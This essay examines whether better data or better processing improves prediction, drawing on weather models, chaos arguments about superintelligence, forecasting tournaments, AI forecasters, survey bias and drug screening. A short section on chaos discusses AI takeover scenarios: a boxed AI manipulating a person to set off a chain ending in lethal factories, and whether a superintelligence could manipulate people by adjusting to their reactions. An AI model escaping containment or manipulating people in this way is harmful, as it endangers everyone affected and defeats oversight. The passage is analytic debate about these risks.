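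Smith, Pope and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning*, got a different result from a similar swap. They trained two models of nearly the same design on eight years of data, one using only global data and the other, Nested-EAGLE, also using more detailed data for the contiguous United States. Within that region, Nested-EAGLE's errors in wind, temperature and humidity near the ground were 30% to 48% smaller than the other model's.

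Nested-EAGLE's forecasts for this region were much better than the other model's near the ground. Its wind forecasts for more than three days ahead were about as accurate as the other model's for one day ahead. The researchers swapped the starting states to find out whether Nested-EAGLE did better because it had learned from better data or because it started each forecast from better data.

Swapping the starting states stopped affecting the wind forecasts within the first six-hour step. Each model soon returned to its usual accuracy, so Nested-EAGLE still did better despite starting from the poorer state. Temperature was similar, although Nested-EAGLE took longer to recover, mostly because the two datasets had different ground heights. Almost all of Nested-EAGLE's advantage therefore came from training.

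Better starting data would thus add very little to either model at first. Smith and colleagues think developers would have to retrain a model to benefit from better observations. Training built the detailed data into Nested-EAGLE, so its advantage can count as either information or processing power, as AlphaZero's trained network can.

The two swaps probably had different effects because they changed data about different parts of the atmosphere. HealDA's extra errors matter most in large weather systems, where errors grow and affect the forecast for days. Nested-EAGLE's better data mostly described conditions near the ground, which a trained model can largely infer from the surrounding weather, so more accurate measurements of them are worth less to it.

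Many improvements to forecasting systems change both the data and the model. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) describe a Google DeepMind system that has a larger network than its predecessor and uses satellite images at least five hours fresher than its other data. They find that the fresher images improve short-range forecasts, especially of rain, but we can't determine how much each change contributed from the overall difference between the old and new systems.

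### Twelve bounces

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos to argue that there are limits on what a superintelligent agent could do. They imagine an agent that has as much thinking power as we like but still has to obey the laws of physics. It can't measure anything perfectly, and chaos will eventually make its remaining uncertainty large enough to matter. They point out that reducing the starting uncertainty extends the prediction horizon only logarithmically, as the horizon formula shows.

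In an essay for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Heninger simplifies pinball to a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is at least 5 cm. The player wants to keep the ball among the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball's path is uncertain by a small distance db. When it hits a disk, this makes the angle of the surface it strikes uncertain by at least db/R. The ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrived, so its new direction is uncertain by twice that amount. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disk, its position is uncertain by at least

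(2L/R) · db = 5 · db.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by at least about 5. If the starting uncertainty is the width of an atom, or 10⁻¹⁰ metres, it reaches 2.4 cm (5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres) after 12 bounces. This is larger than the radius of a disk, so the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre would let the player predict about three bounces. Improving its accuracy a millionfold, to the width of an atom, would add between eight and nine more bounces. Beyond that, quantum mechanics limits prediction, because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain.

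Calculating the ball's path takes very little processing power because the geometry is simple. A faster computer wouldn't help a player whose computer was already fast enough. Heninger says that a superintelligence might predict the eighth bounce better than people can, but only by using its intelligence to get better information, through better cameras, or to make the ball and board more precisely. He concludes that no agent could predict more than 12 bounces, and that this limits any agent's skill.

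The first conclusion holds for a player who launches the ball and leaves it alone. The second doesn't follow, because a player may be able to score well without predicting many bounces. Heninger himself notes that professional players catch the ball on their flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the most chaotic parts of the board. A reviewer of his essay *You can't predict a game of pinball* on the forum LessWrong quotes the writer Gwern's claim that professionals can keep a ball in play for days.

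Heninger and Johnson also accept that an agent may predict the statistics of a chaotic system after it can no longer predict the details. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next year, but we can estimate the chance of rain from past records. A superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed, unless the patterns change unpredictably.

### Short-term and long-term goals

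Barak and Edelman make a related argument about long-term goals in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, though they say their claims are likely rather than proven. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), they think intelligence helps most with short-term goals, for which detailed predictions are possible. Over longer periods, even the best agents have to rely on rules of thumb, so extra intelligence gives less advantage. A chief executive with AI advisers might then run a company as well as a superintelligent AI could.

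As evidence, they use Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They take the second group's jobs to involve longer-term goals.

AI Impacts replies that finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them are also difficult. In its view, chaos reduces the benefit of each further increase in intelligence, but the best possible performance may still take a great deal of it. Another possible explanation for the Swedish data is that chief executives need charm as well as intelligence, so companies accept a little less of one to get more of the other. AI Impacts expects a superintelligent agent to keep an advantage over people with AI advisers, although a smaller one than many would assume.

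The Swedish data are weak evidence because they compare people only with other people, so they can't show what would happen if one competitor were far outside the human range. Seeing slightly further ahead may also be very valuable. Gupta and colleagues say that one extra day of skill in weather forecasts has taken about a decade of conventional model development. If an agent had a near-perfect model and could measure the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately than its rivals, the horizon formula would give it about ten more days. That could be enough to move ships or harvest crops before anyone else knew about a storm.

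### Steering instead of predicting

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out that people deal with unpredictable weather partly by forecasting better and partly by finding ways to handle whatever comes. A house with a sound roof is useful in any weather, so its owner doesn't need a forecast to decide whether to sleep indoors.

Suppose a farmer must choose between a crop for wet years and a crop for dry years, and wet and dry years are equally likely. The right crop earns 100 and the wrong one earns 40. A more inventive farmer can design a system of drains and irrigation that costs 15 and produces a full harvest in either kind of year. The table shows what each farmer earns on average after costs.

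| | No forecast | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farmer | 70 | 100 |
| Inventive farmer | 85 | 100 |

The forecast is worth 30 to the ordinary farmer but only 15 to the inventive one, who can build the system instead. The interaction term is −15, so information and processing power are substitutes here. If the system cost the inventive farmer nothing to build, the forecast would be worth nothing to this farmer, and chaos would limit the farmer's predictions but not the farm's earnings.

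An agent can also keep correcting a chaotic system while it runs. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can replace one another. For example, the hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, but a simple control system can hold it in place by reacting quickly. The commenter also cites a 2021 economics paper by Millner and Heyen on how being able to control events reduces the need for long-range forecasts.

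Suppose a pinball player could measure the ball after every bounce and nudge it back to within a tenth of a millimetre of the planned path. By the next bounce the error would have grown to about half a millimetre, and the player could correct it again. The ball could stay among the disks indefinitely, even though the player never predicted more than one bounce ahead.

This player needs far less precision than one who launches the ball and leaves it alone, but needs new measurements throughout the game. If each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by 5, the player loses log₂5 (about 2.3) bits of information each time. To keep control, the player must gain at least that much information from the next measurement, and no amount of computing on old measurements can replace it.

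Critics of Heninger and Johnson add that chaos can make a system easier to steer, since a very small push at the right moment can have a large effect later. But the agent again needs accurate measurements and a good model to know which push will have the effect it wants. AI Impacts notes that people can influence the weather a little by seeding clouds, but that controlling it would require daily adjustments as new uncertainties grew.

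Heninger and Johnson also think that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour impossible to predict, which could make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. The evidence for this is less clear than for the weather. AI Impacts says that individual neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but that chaos is usually hard to tell from noise in whole-brain recordings. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* replies that people manipulate one another all the time. They do so without simulating anyone's brain, and they can adjust to how the other person reacts, much as the pinball player does.

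The argument from chaos is strongest against plans that depend on a long chain of events with no chance to intervene along the way. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends with factories capable of killing everyone. If the AI couldn't observe or influence anything after its first remark, the plan would almost certainly fail, however intelligent the AI was. If it could keep talking to people and observing them, it would need to predict only as far as its next chance to intervene.

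## Forecasting tournaments: dividing accuracy into bias, information and noise

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same questions, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The questions cover events such as wars, elections and trade deals. People who forecast these events have no models like those that weather forecasters can test against the same atmosphere every day, and each question comes up only once.

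Most tournaments use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain a 60% chance scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if it rains and 0.6² = 0.36 if it stays dry, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the chance of rain really is 60%, a 60% forecast averages 0.24, and any other forecast averages a higher score. Someone with enough evidence to say 90% and be right nine times in ten averages 0.09.

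### Relevant and irrelevant coins

A forecaster can score poorly by knowing too little or by using what they know badly. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates these causes with a statistical model. It introduces the model with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability that both tosses land heads.

A forecaster who sees neither toss should give two heads a 25% chance. One who sees the first toss should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. The second forecaster's answers vary from round to round, but this variation reflects information because it follows the result. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36% without seeing a toss, and this forecast is biased because it is too high on average.

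Noise is variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the result. Suppose a forecaster sees an unrelated coin toss and mistakes it for the first toss. This forecaster also says 0% or 50%, but at random. Another forecaster sees the real first toss but mistakes an unrelated toss for the second. This forecaster says 100% if both observed tosses are heads and 0% otherwise, and is wrong a quarter of the time. The table shows the average Brier scores.

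| | Ignores the unrelated toss | Counts the unrelated toss |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't see the first toss | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| Sees the first toss | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Seeing the first toss improves the score by 0.0625 for a forecaster who ignores the unrelated coin, but does not improve it for one who counts that coin. Information and the ability to ignore noise are therefore complements here, with an interaction term of 0.0625.

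### The assumptions of the model

In a real tournament, nobody can list the coins. The model therefore uses a single variable, Z*, for the sum of all signals, past or future, that bear on an event. The event happens if Z* is above zero. Z* follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance 1, centred so that events happen as often in the model as in the data.

A forecaster picks up some of the relevant signals, mixes in irrelevant ones and arrives at a different sum, Z. The three components are

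bias = E[Z] − E[Z*],

information γ = Cov(Z, Z*),

noise δ = Var(Z) − γ.

The covariance measures how closely the forecaster's sum follows the true one. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means knowing everything relevant, including what hasn't happened yet. The forecaster reports the probability Φ(Z/√(1 − γ)), where Φ, the cumulative normal curve, turns any number into a probability.

This formula assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. Without that assumption, the model couldn't separate the components. Forecasters who knew how noisy they were would make more cautious forecasts, which would look exactly like those of noise-free people with information of only γ²/(γ + δ). For example, the researchers estimate that untrained individuals had information (γ) of 0.34 and noise (δ) of 0.91. If these people had corrected for their noise, their forecasts would have matched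 those of noise-free people with information of about 0.09. So whether we call a forecaster noisy or ignorant depends partly on how much we think forecasters know about their own noise.

The model also assumes that everyone in a group has the same expected bias, information and noise, and that the questions are independent of one another. Independence is roughly right for this tournament, where the average correlation between forecasts on different questions was 0.12. The assumption that group members are alike is more doubtful. If some are habitually optimistic and others habitually pessimistic, the model counts the difference as noise. Satopää and colleagues accept that their noise term could include systematic effects that the model leaves out, although the method recovered the true values fairly well from simulated data.

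### Four years of geopolitical questions

They applied the model to a tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Thousands of people took part through the Good Judgment Project. A typical question, asked in September 2011, was whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of the year, which it did not. The analysis covers yes-or-no questions that stayed open for up to 180 days, and uses the forecasts that people held 30 days before each question was resolved.

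The organisers randomly assigned some people to a tutorial on probability and some to teams that debated their forecasts. Each year they named the top 2% "superforecasters" and put them in teams with each other. The last three columns of the table show how much each component reduced the Brier score, as a percentage of the comparison group's expected Brier score under the model.

| Comparison | Actual Brier score | Bias | Information | Noise |
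|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals: untrained and trained | 0.21 → 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Teams: untrained and trained | 0.18 → 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Untrained people: alone and in teams | 0.22 → 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Trained people: alone and in teams | 0.19 → 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14 → 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.19 → 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

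Lower noise accounts for almost 90% of the gain from training individuals and about half of the superforecasters' advantage over untrained individuals. This surprised the researchers, who had designed the training to reduce biases. They conclude that superforecasters succeed more by avoiding random error than by reading the news with unusual insight.

The fit isn't perfect, since the three components in the last row add up to 47% but the actual score fell by more than half. The superforecasters also earned their places through past results, so these rows don't show what would happen if an organisation put random employees in elite teams.

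The small share for information needs care too, because the estimated information nearly doubled between untrained individuals and superforecasters, from 0.32 to 0.60. Noise fell from 1.02 to 0.28. The components interact, so the researchers use a Shapley split to average over the possible orders. To see how much the order matters, take events that are equally likely to happen or not, and forecasters with no bias. The model's formula then gives these Brier scores:

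| | Noise of 1.02 | Noise of 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Information of 0.32 | 0.293 | 0.236 |
| Information of 0.60 | 0.259 | 0.193 |

The extra information is worth 0.034 to the noisier forecaster and 0.044 to the less noisy one, so information and noise reduction are again complements, though only weakly.

The order matters more for the paper's boldest estimate, the one for noise. Satopää and colleagues calculate that eliminating noise would remove roughly half of the comparison groups' error, and that eliminating bias and supplying full information would each remove about a quarter. But these figures are averages that include cases in which forecasters first learn everything, even the future, and remain as noisy as before. In the example above, removing all the worst forecaster's noise and changing nothing else would lower the score by about a third, from 0.293 to 0.198. The remaining 0.198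 would come entirely from missing information, so a forecaster who had stopped making avoidable errors could reduce it only by increasing γ.

### What the model counts as information

Such a forecaster wouldn't necessarily need more data, because information in the model is the part of the relevant signals that a forecaster picks up and uses. It rises if the forecaster gets a better newspaper or reads the same one more carefully. In a small laboratory test, the researchers asked people to predict how computer players would behave in a repeated game, and showed some participants about twice as many past rounds as others. The model's estimate of information was correctly higher for the group that saw more rounds. But in the tournament, anyone could read the news that superforecasters read, so skill and effort probably explain much of their higher γ.

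Bias and noise are processing errors, while information depends on both the data and the skill to use it. We therefore can't use the three shares to decide how to divide a budget between better data and better reasoning. When noise has the largest share, one kind of processing error mattered a lot in this tournament, but data may also have mattered.

Averaging many people's forecasts can improve processing without new data. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2023) used the same model to find out why. Simple averaging helped almost entirely by reducing noise. For untrained individuals, lower noise improved the Brier score by 0.07, but the average also had more bias and less information than a typical individual forecast, which worsened the score by 0.02.

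Averaging forecasts loses information when the forecasters know different things. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Together, the two pieces justify odds of 49 to 9, or 84%, but the average of the forecasts is still 70%. If both had found the same piece, 70% would be right. Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, improved all three components. So did a statistical method that treats some of the disagreement between forecasters as a sign of private knowledge.

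### AI forecasters with and without the news

Language models make it easier to vary information and processing separately, because researchers can give the same question to several models, with and without the news. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 230 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The questions opened and closed between March and May 2026, after the models' training data ended or, where that date is unknown, after their release. Each model forecast each question on several dates. In one setting it had only the question. In another it could also run code and search a collection of 18.8 million news articles, limited to those dated up to the day of the forecast.

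Most questions had more than two possible answers, so the researchers added up the squared errors for all of them. On this scale the worst score is 2, and giving every answer the same probability scores 0.771 on average. Here are the results for an older and a newer model from OpenAI.

| | No tools | News search and code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.708 | 0.586 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.650 | 0.554 |

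The tools improve the older model's score by 0.122 and the newer one's by 0.096. The interaction term is −0.026, so a better model and access to news are mild substitutes. The term is almost the same, −0.023, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8. But it is +0.012 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the sign isn't consistent even in comparisons between neighbouring versions of a model. Among all 12 models, the one with the best score without tools gained the least from them, and the two with the worst scores gained the most.

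The choice of measure also matters. The tools improved the Brier score of gpt-oss-120b, one of the weakest models, by 0.197, about twice as much as they improved GPT-5.6 Sol's. But the share of forecasts in which the model's favoured answer was correct rose by similar amounts, 9.5 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 9.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By that measure, the two improvements are almost exactly separable. The comparison is slightly imprecise because nearly a fifth of gpt-oss-120b's answers with tools were unusable, and the researchers scored those as if the model had given every answer the same probability.

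The tables also don't fully separate data from processing. A newer model may have learned more recent facts in training, and the tools let a model both read and calculate. The change in scores over time is clearer evidence of the value of news, because the models and tools stayed the same while the archive grew. Between the first and last third of a question's life, the average score with tools improved from 0.670 to 0.606, while the score without tools stayed near 0.769.

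Better processing also helped a model find more in a fixed archive. Ye and colleagues trained a small model on records of a larger model's research. Its score improved from 0.924 to 0.749 (lower is better), and it used its tools 3.7 times per forecast instead of 1.4. Under Satopää's model, part of that gain would probably count as information, even though the archive was unchanged.

News can also make a forecaster worse. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) reports tests of two small models on 500 forecasts. Retrieved articles worsened one model's Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250 and the other's from 0.192 to 0.226. The scores worsened because of bias, even though both models became slightly better at giving higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that didn't. With articles, the first model's average forecast rose from 33% to 49%, although only about 15% of the events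 happened. A prompt that asked for better-calibrated forecasts lowered its average forecast to 39% and its Brier score to 0.184.

The effect also varies by subject. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), news snippets improved models' forecasts on some subjects, such as finance and sport, and worsened them on others, such as entertainment and technology. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because these models are far from ideal agents.

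### Room above the best people

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think such events are hard for anyone to predict, so greater intelligence would soon stop helping. Teams are a demanding standard because they can already remove much of their noise by averaging their forecasts.

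According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus beat AI bots in each of the four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

The gap then closed quickly. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the difference between old and new questions.

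Some of the systems may also owe their accuracy to market prices. Half of the benchmark draws on prediction platforms, and forecasters can see the current market price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest here, but an independent analysis supports its concern. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters, reliably beat the price they received. A price already contains other people's information and reasoning, so a forecaster can match it with little of their own.

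The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest in which people and bots forecast the same live questions. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In a field of hundreds, other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak.

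Some AI companies try to win with better data. Mantic, for example, gives its system paywalled datasets. But Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and he beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. One contest isn't enough to rule out luck, but his result suggests that expensive data weren't essential.

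Much of the AIs' advantage may come from reading public material that people don't have time for. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, reports that Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. The forecaster estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. The documents were available to everyone, so processing power produced what counts as information in Satopää's model.

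The win counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction but doesn't refute it. The cup's human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world and didn't compete as trained teams, and the questions covered only about four months. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* says that the leading AI companies haven't accepted its invitation to a proper match against superforecasters. AI also seems weaker on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still expect top superforecasters to do better on these.

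We can infer even less from a win about the best possible accuracy, because a ranking only compares the entrants with one another. If the best person has an average Brier score of 0.12 and an AI has 0.11, the AI wins whether the best possible score on those questions is 0.10, which leaves little room for improvement, or 0.03, which leaves much more.

One way to estimate the limit on forecasting accuracy is to measure how much sophisticated methods improve on simple ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes an argument by Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of forecasts about sport and film revenues. Prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6%, so most of the remaining error may be chance that no method can remove.

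The essay replies that sports leagues deliberately keep their contests even. On sports questions, markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by about 0.04 Brier points, but on Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions, the professionals beat it by 0.13. So world events, at least those chosen for tournaments, are more predictable than sport. The essay makes three rough guesses at the limit, based on past advances in forecasting and chess. By these guesses, if a market puts an event at 50% and the event then happens, the best possible AI would on average have given it a probability between 54% and 62%. The essay gives a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people, but calls its figures back-of-the-envelope estimates.

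Past gains in skill have also let people forecast further ahead. According to the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen and which wouldn't, as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Before anyone had identified superforecasters, that level of accuracy might have seemed impossible beyond 60 days.

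Narayanan and Kapoor are right that forecasting accuracy has a limit, since some of the causes of next year's events don't exist yet. But their argument also requires the limit to be close to what trained people already achieve, and the difficulty of the events doesn't establish that. We would expect parity between AI and people if both had reached the limit, but also if AI were still improving and in the process of overtaking people. Later results could distinguish these cases. If better models and better data stop improving scores soon after AI passes the best human teams, the limit is probably near that level. If better models keep improving scores on the same archive of news, people had missed usable information in it.

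## Surveys and drug screening: quality against quantity of data

Averaging many forecasts cancels the errors that vary between forecasters, but not the errors they share. Surveys have the same weakness. If the people who answer differ from those who don't, collecting more answers makes the average steadier but doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the truth.

### The error of an average

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula that separates the quality of a sample from its quantity. Suppose n people out of a population of N answer a question, and let f = n/N be the fraction who answer. The error of the simple average is

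sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The first term, ρ, measures quality. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between whether people answer and what their answer is or would have been. The second term measures quantity and is zero when everyone answers. The third, σ, is the standard deviation of the answers in the population. If everyone held the same view, σ would be zero and one answer would be enough. The formula is pure algebra, so it holds for any sample in which people answer truthfully.

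Meng applies it to the US presidential election of 2016. He guesses that all the major polls put together reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. From a large election survey, he estimates that ρ was about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump. If voters were evenly split, σ was 0.5, and the error was

−0.005 × √99 × 0.5 = −0.025,

which puts Trump's support 2.5 percentage points too low. A random sample of 400 people has a typical error of 0.5/√400 = 0.025, the same size. The 2.3 million answers were therefore worth about as much as 400 from a random sample.

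A small difference in response rates is enough to produce a correlation of 0.005. It would arise if 9.5 of every 1,000 Trump supporters answered, compared with 10.5 of every 1,000 other voters. But in a random sample from a population this large, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.00005, a hundred times smaller. Meng warns that more data can make people more confident in wrong conclusions. A pollster who treated the 2.3 million answers as a random sample would report a margin of error below 0.1 points, when the right figure was about 5.

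Under the formula, getting more answers reduces the error if ρ stays the same, but it may not. If the pollsters had reached ten times as many people and Trump supporters had still made up 47.5% of them, the error would still have been 2.5 points. The size of ρ would have risen to about 0.017, offsetting the larger sample.

A large dataset can give a smaller error than a better-sampled small one when it covers most of the population. Meng compares administrative records that cover 80% of people with a survey that contacts a random 1% and gets answers from 60% of them. The records give the smaller error unless their ρ, the correlation between whether a person is included and the value being measured, is more than about 26 times the survey's. If the records covered only half the population, the threshold would be about 13 times.

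### Counting the vaccinated

In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues (2021) compared three online surveys from January to May 2021 with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count of adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. They could calculate ρ, which is rarely possible, because they had this count.

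| Survey | Responses | Overestimate in mid-May |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 a week | 4.2 points |

The CDC's count may be slightly wrong, but even if it were off by 5%, the Facebook survey would still be 14 to 20 points too high. In April, that survey's estimate of the national vaccination rate was less accurate than one from a random sample of 10 people would typically be. The Axios–Ipsos survey was also too high by May, but its margins of error were wide enough to include the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves.

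Surveys in other countries had similar problems. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a survey with about 25,000 responses had an average error of 37%, while one with about 2,700 had an average error of 14%. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys of people aged 18 to 59 and found estimates that ranged from 10.7 points too low to 17.8 points too high.

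A small sample does not guarantee accuracy. Bradley and colleagues found that two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys missed the CDC's figure. Axios–Ipsos stood out because of how it found people. It recruited by post from a list of home addresses and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none, whereas the Facebook survey could reach only active Facebook users.

The researchers also tested how much of the difference came from weighting. Both surveys gave extra weight to groups that were underrepresented among their respondents, but Axios–Ipsos adjusted for more traits, including education and race. When the researchers adjusted one wave of Axios–Ipsos only for age and gender, as the Facebook survey did, its estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey in the same period. So most of the difference came from who answered. The Census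 survey adjusted for education and race and was still more than 10 points too high in late May.

In *Big data, big problems* (2021), Reinhart and Tibshirani, who ran the Facebook survey, objected to an earlier draft of this analysis. They had designed the survey to detect local outbreaks and changes over time, not to estimate a national total. Suppose an official wants to send help to the states with the lowest vaccination rates. An overestimate of 10 points in every state leaves the states' ranking unchanged, while a national sample of 1,000 has only about 20 people per state, too few to rank them. Reinhart and Tibshirani calculated that matching their survey's ranking would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people on 27 March and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer.

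Bradley and colleagues reply that the bias wasn't constant, since the two large surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. They also found that the rank correlation between the Facebook survey's ordering of states and the CDC's was only 0.31 in March, although it reached 0.78 in May. Reinhart and Tibshirani attribute the low March figure to the states' similar vaccination rates, which made them hard to rank even with a good sample.

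Both sides can be right, because they judge the Facebook survey for different purposes. It was worth only about 10 people's responses for estimating the national rate, but it was quite good for ranking states once they had diverged. Blackwell's ordering would rank it above the small survey, or below it, only if one of the two were at least as good for every decision, and neither was.

### What the respondents can't reveal

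A better computer could not have detected the bias from the answers alone. Suppose 47.5% of a poll's respondents support Trump. It may be that half of all voters support him but his supporters answer less often, or that 47.5% of voters support him and everyone is equally likely to answer. Both cases produce the same answers, so any method of analysing those answers must give the same estimate in both, and it will be wrong in at least one. Meng points out that everyone in the sample has answered, so the sample contains no direct information about how answering relates to opinion.

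This limit applies to a superintelligent agent too, but only if the survey answers are its only information. It might also know how polls went wrong in earlier elections, or which people tend to distrust pollsters. That knowledge could help a great deal, but it is information from outside the sample.

*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways statisticians use such information. One is to estimate how likely each kind of person was to respond and give more weight to those who were less likely to. Another is to predict the answers of people who didn't respond from the answers of similar people who did. A third combines the two, and can work if either the model of who responds or the model of how they answer is right. These methods generally need a smaller random sample for comparison, or facts about the whole population.

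Suppose half of all adults have degrees, and 70% of graduates and 50% of other adults are vaccinated, so the true rate is 60%. A survey in which 80% of respondents are graduates would give an estimate of 66%. An analyst who knows from a census that only half of adults have degrees can weight the two groups equally and get 60%. This correction requires both the census figure, or similar outside data, and knowledge of how to weight, and neither alone removes any of the error. The outside data and the processing are therefore complements, with an interaction term of 6 percentage points of error removed.

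The correction works here because education explains who responds. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives the general condition, which is that the chance of an answer being missing depends only on things the analyst has observed. The analyst can then avoid the bias by taking that chance into account. If the chance depends on the missing answer itself, the observed data aren't enough to correct the bias.

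For example, vaccinated people might be more willing to take part, whatever their education. Suppose 80% of the graduates who respond are vaccinated, and 60% of the other respondents. The unadjusted estimate is 76%, and weighting by education lowers it to 70%, still 10 points too high. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) reports abundant evidence that online samples can have this problem, and says that analysts can't completely undo some kinds of selection without stronger assumptions or knowledge of how people came to respond.

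A model of who responds can supply those assumptions. Lafférs et al. (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, used one to estimate the link between whether people respond and what they would answer. The correction was substantial for a few questions about attitudes, including life satisfaction, but negligible for most. They present the life satisfaction result as an illustration of how sensitive the figures are, not as a definitive correction, which seems right because the adjustment depends so much on the model.

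An independent count provides a more reliable basis for correcting a survey. Bradley and colleagues report that another American survey began weighting its answers in June 2021 so that its vaccination rate matched the CDC's. This removed the error in that figure by design. It might also improve the survey's other estimates, if the same kinds of people were missing for the same reasons.

### Picking the best of many candidates

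Drug researchers face a similar choice between testing more molecules and using a test that better predicts which molecules will help patients. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) tries to explain why new drugs became more expensive to develop while research tools improved. During the 1980s and 1990s, chemists became able to make perhaps 800 times as many molecules a year, and DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

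A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a laboratory tests n molecules and picks the one with the best result. Measure both the test results and the true benefit to patients in standard deviations from the average molecule, and assume that both follow bell curves with a correlation of r. A molecule that scores y on the test then has an expected benefit of r × y. If m(n) is the average highest score among n random draws from a bell curve, the molecule that the laboratory picks has an expected benefit of

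r × m(n).

The highest of 10,000 draws averages 3.85, and the highest of 1,000,000 averages 4.86. The table shows the expected benefit for two tests.

| | 10,000 molecules | 1,000,000 molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.3 | 1.16 | 1.46 |
| Correlation of 0.4 | 1.54 | 1.95 |

Raising the test's correlation from 0.3 to 0.4 helps more than testing a hundred times as many molecules. With the poorer test, the laboratory would have to test about four million molecules instead of 10,000 to get the same benefit. The two improvements are also complements, because the gain from making both exceeds the sum of their separate gains by 0.10.

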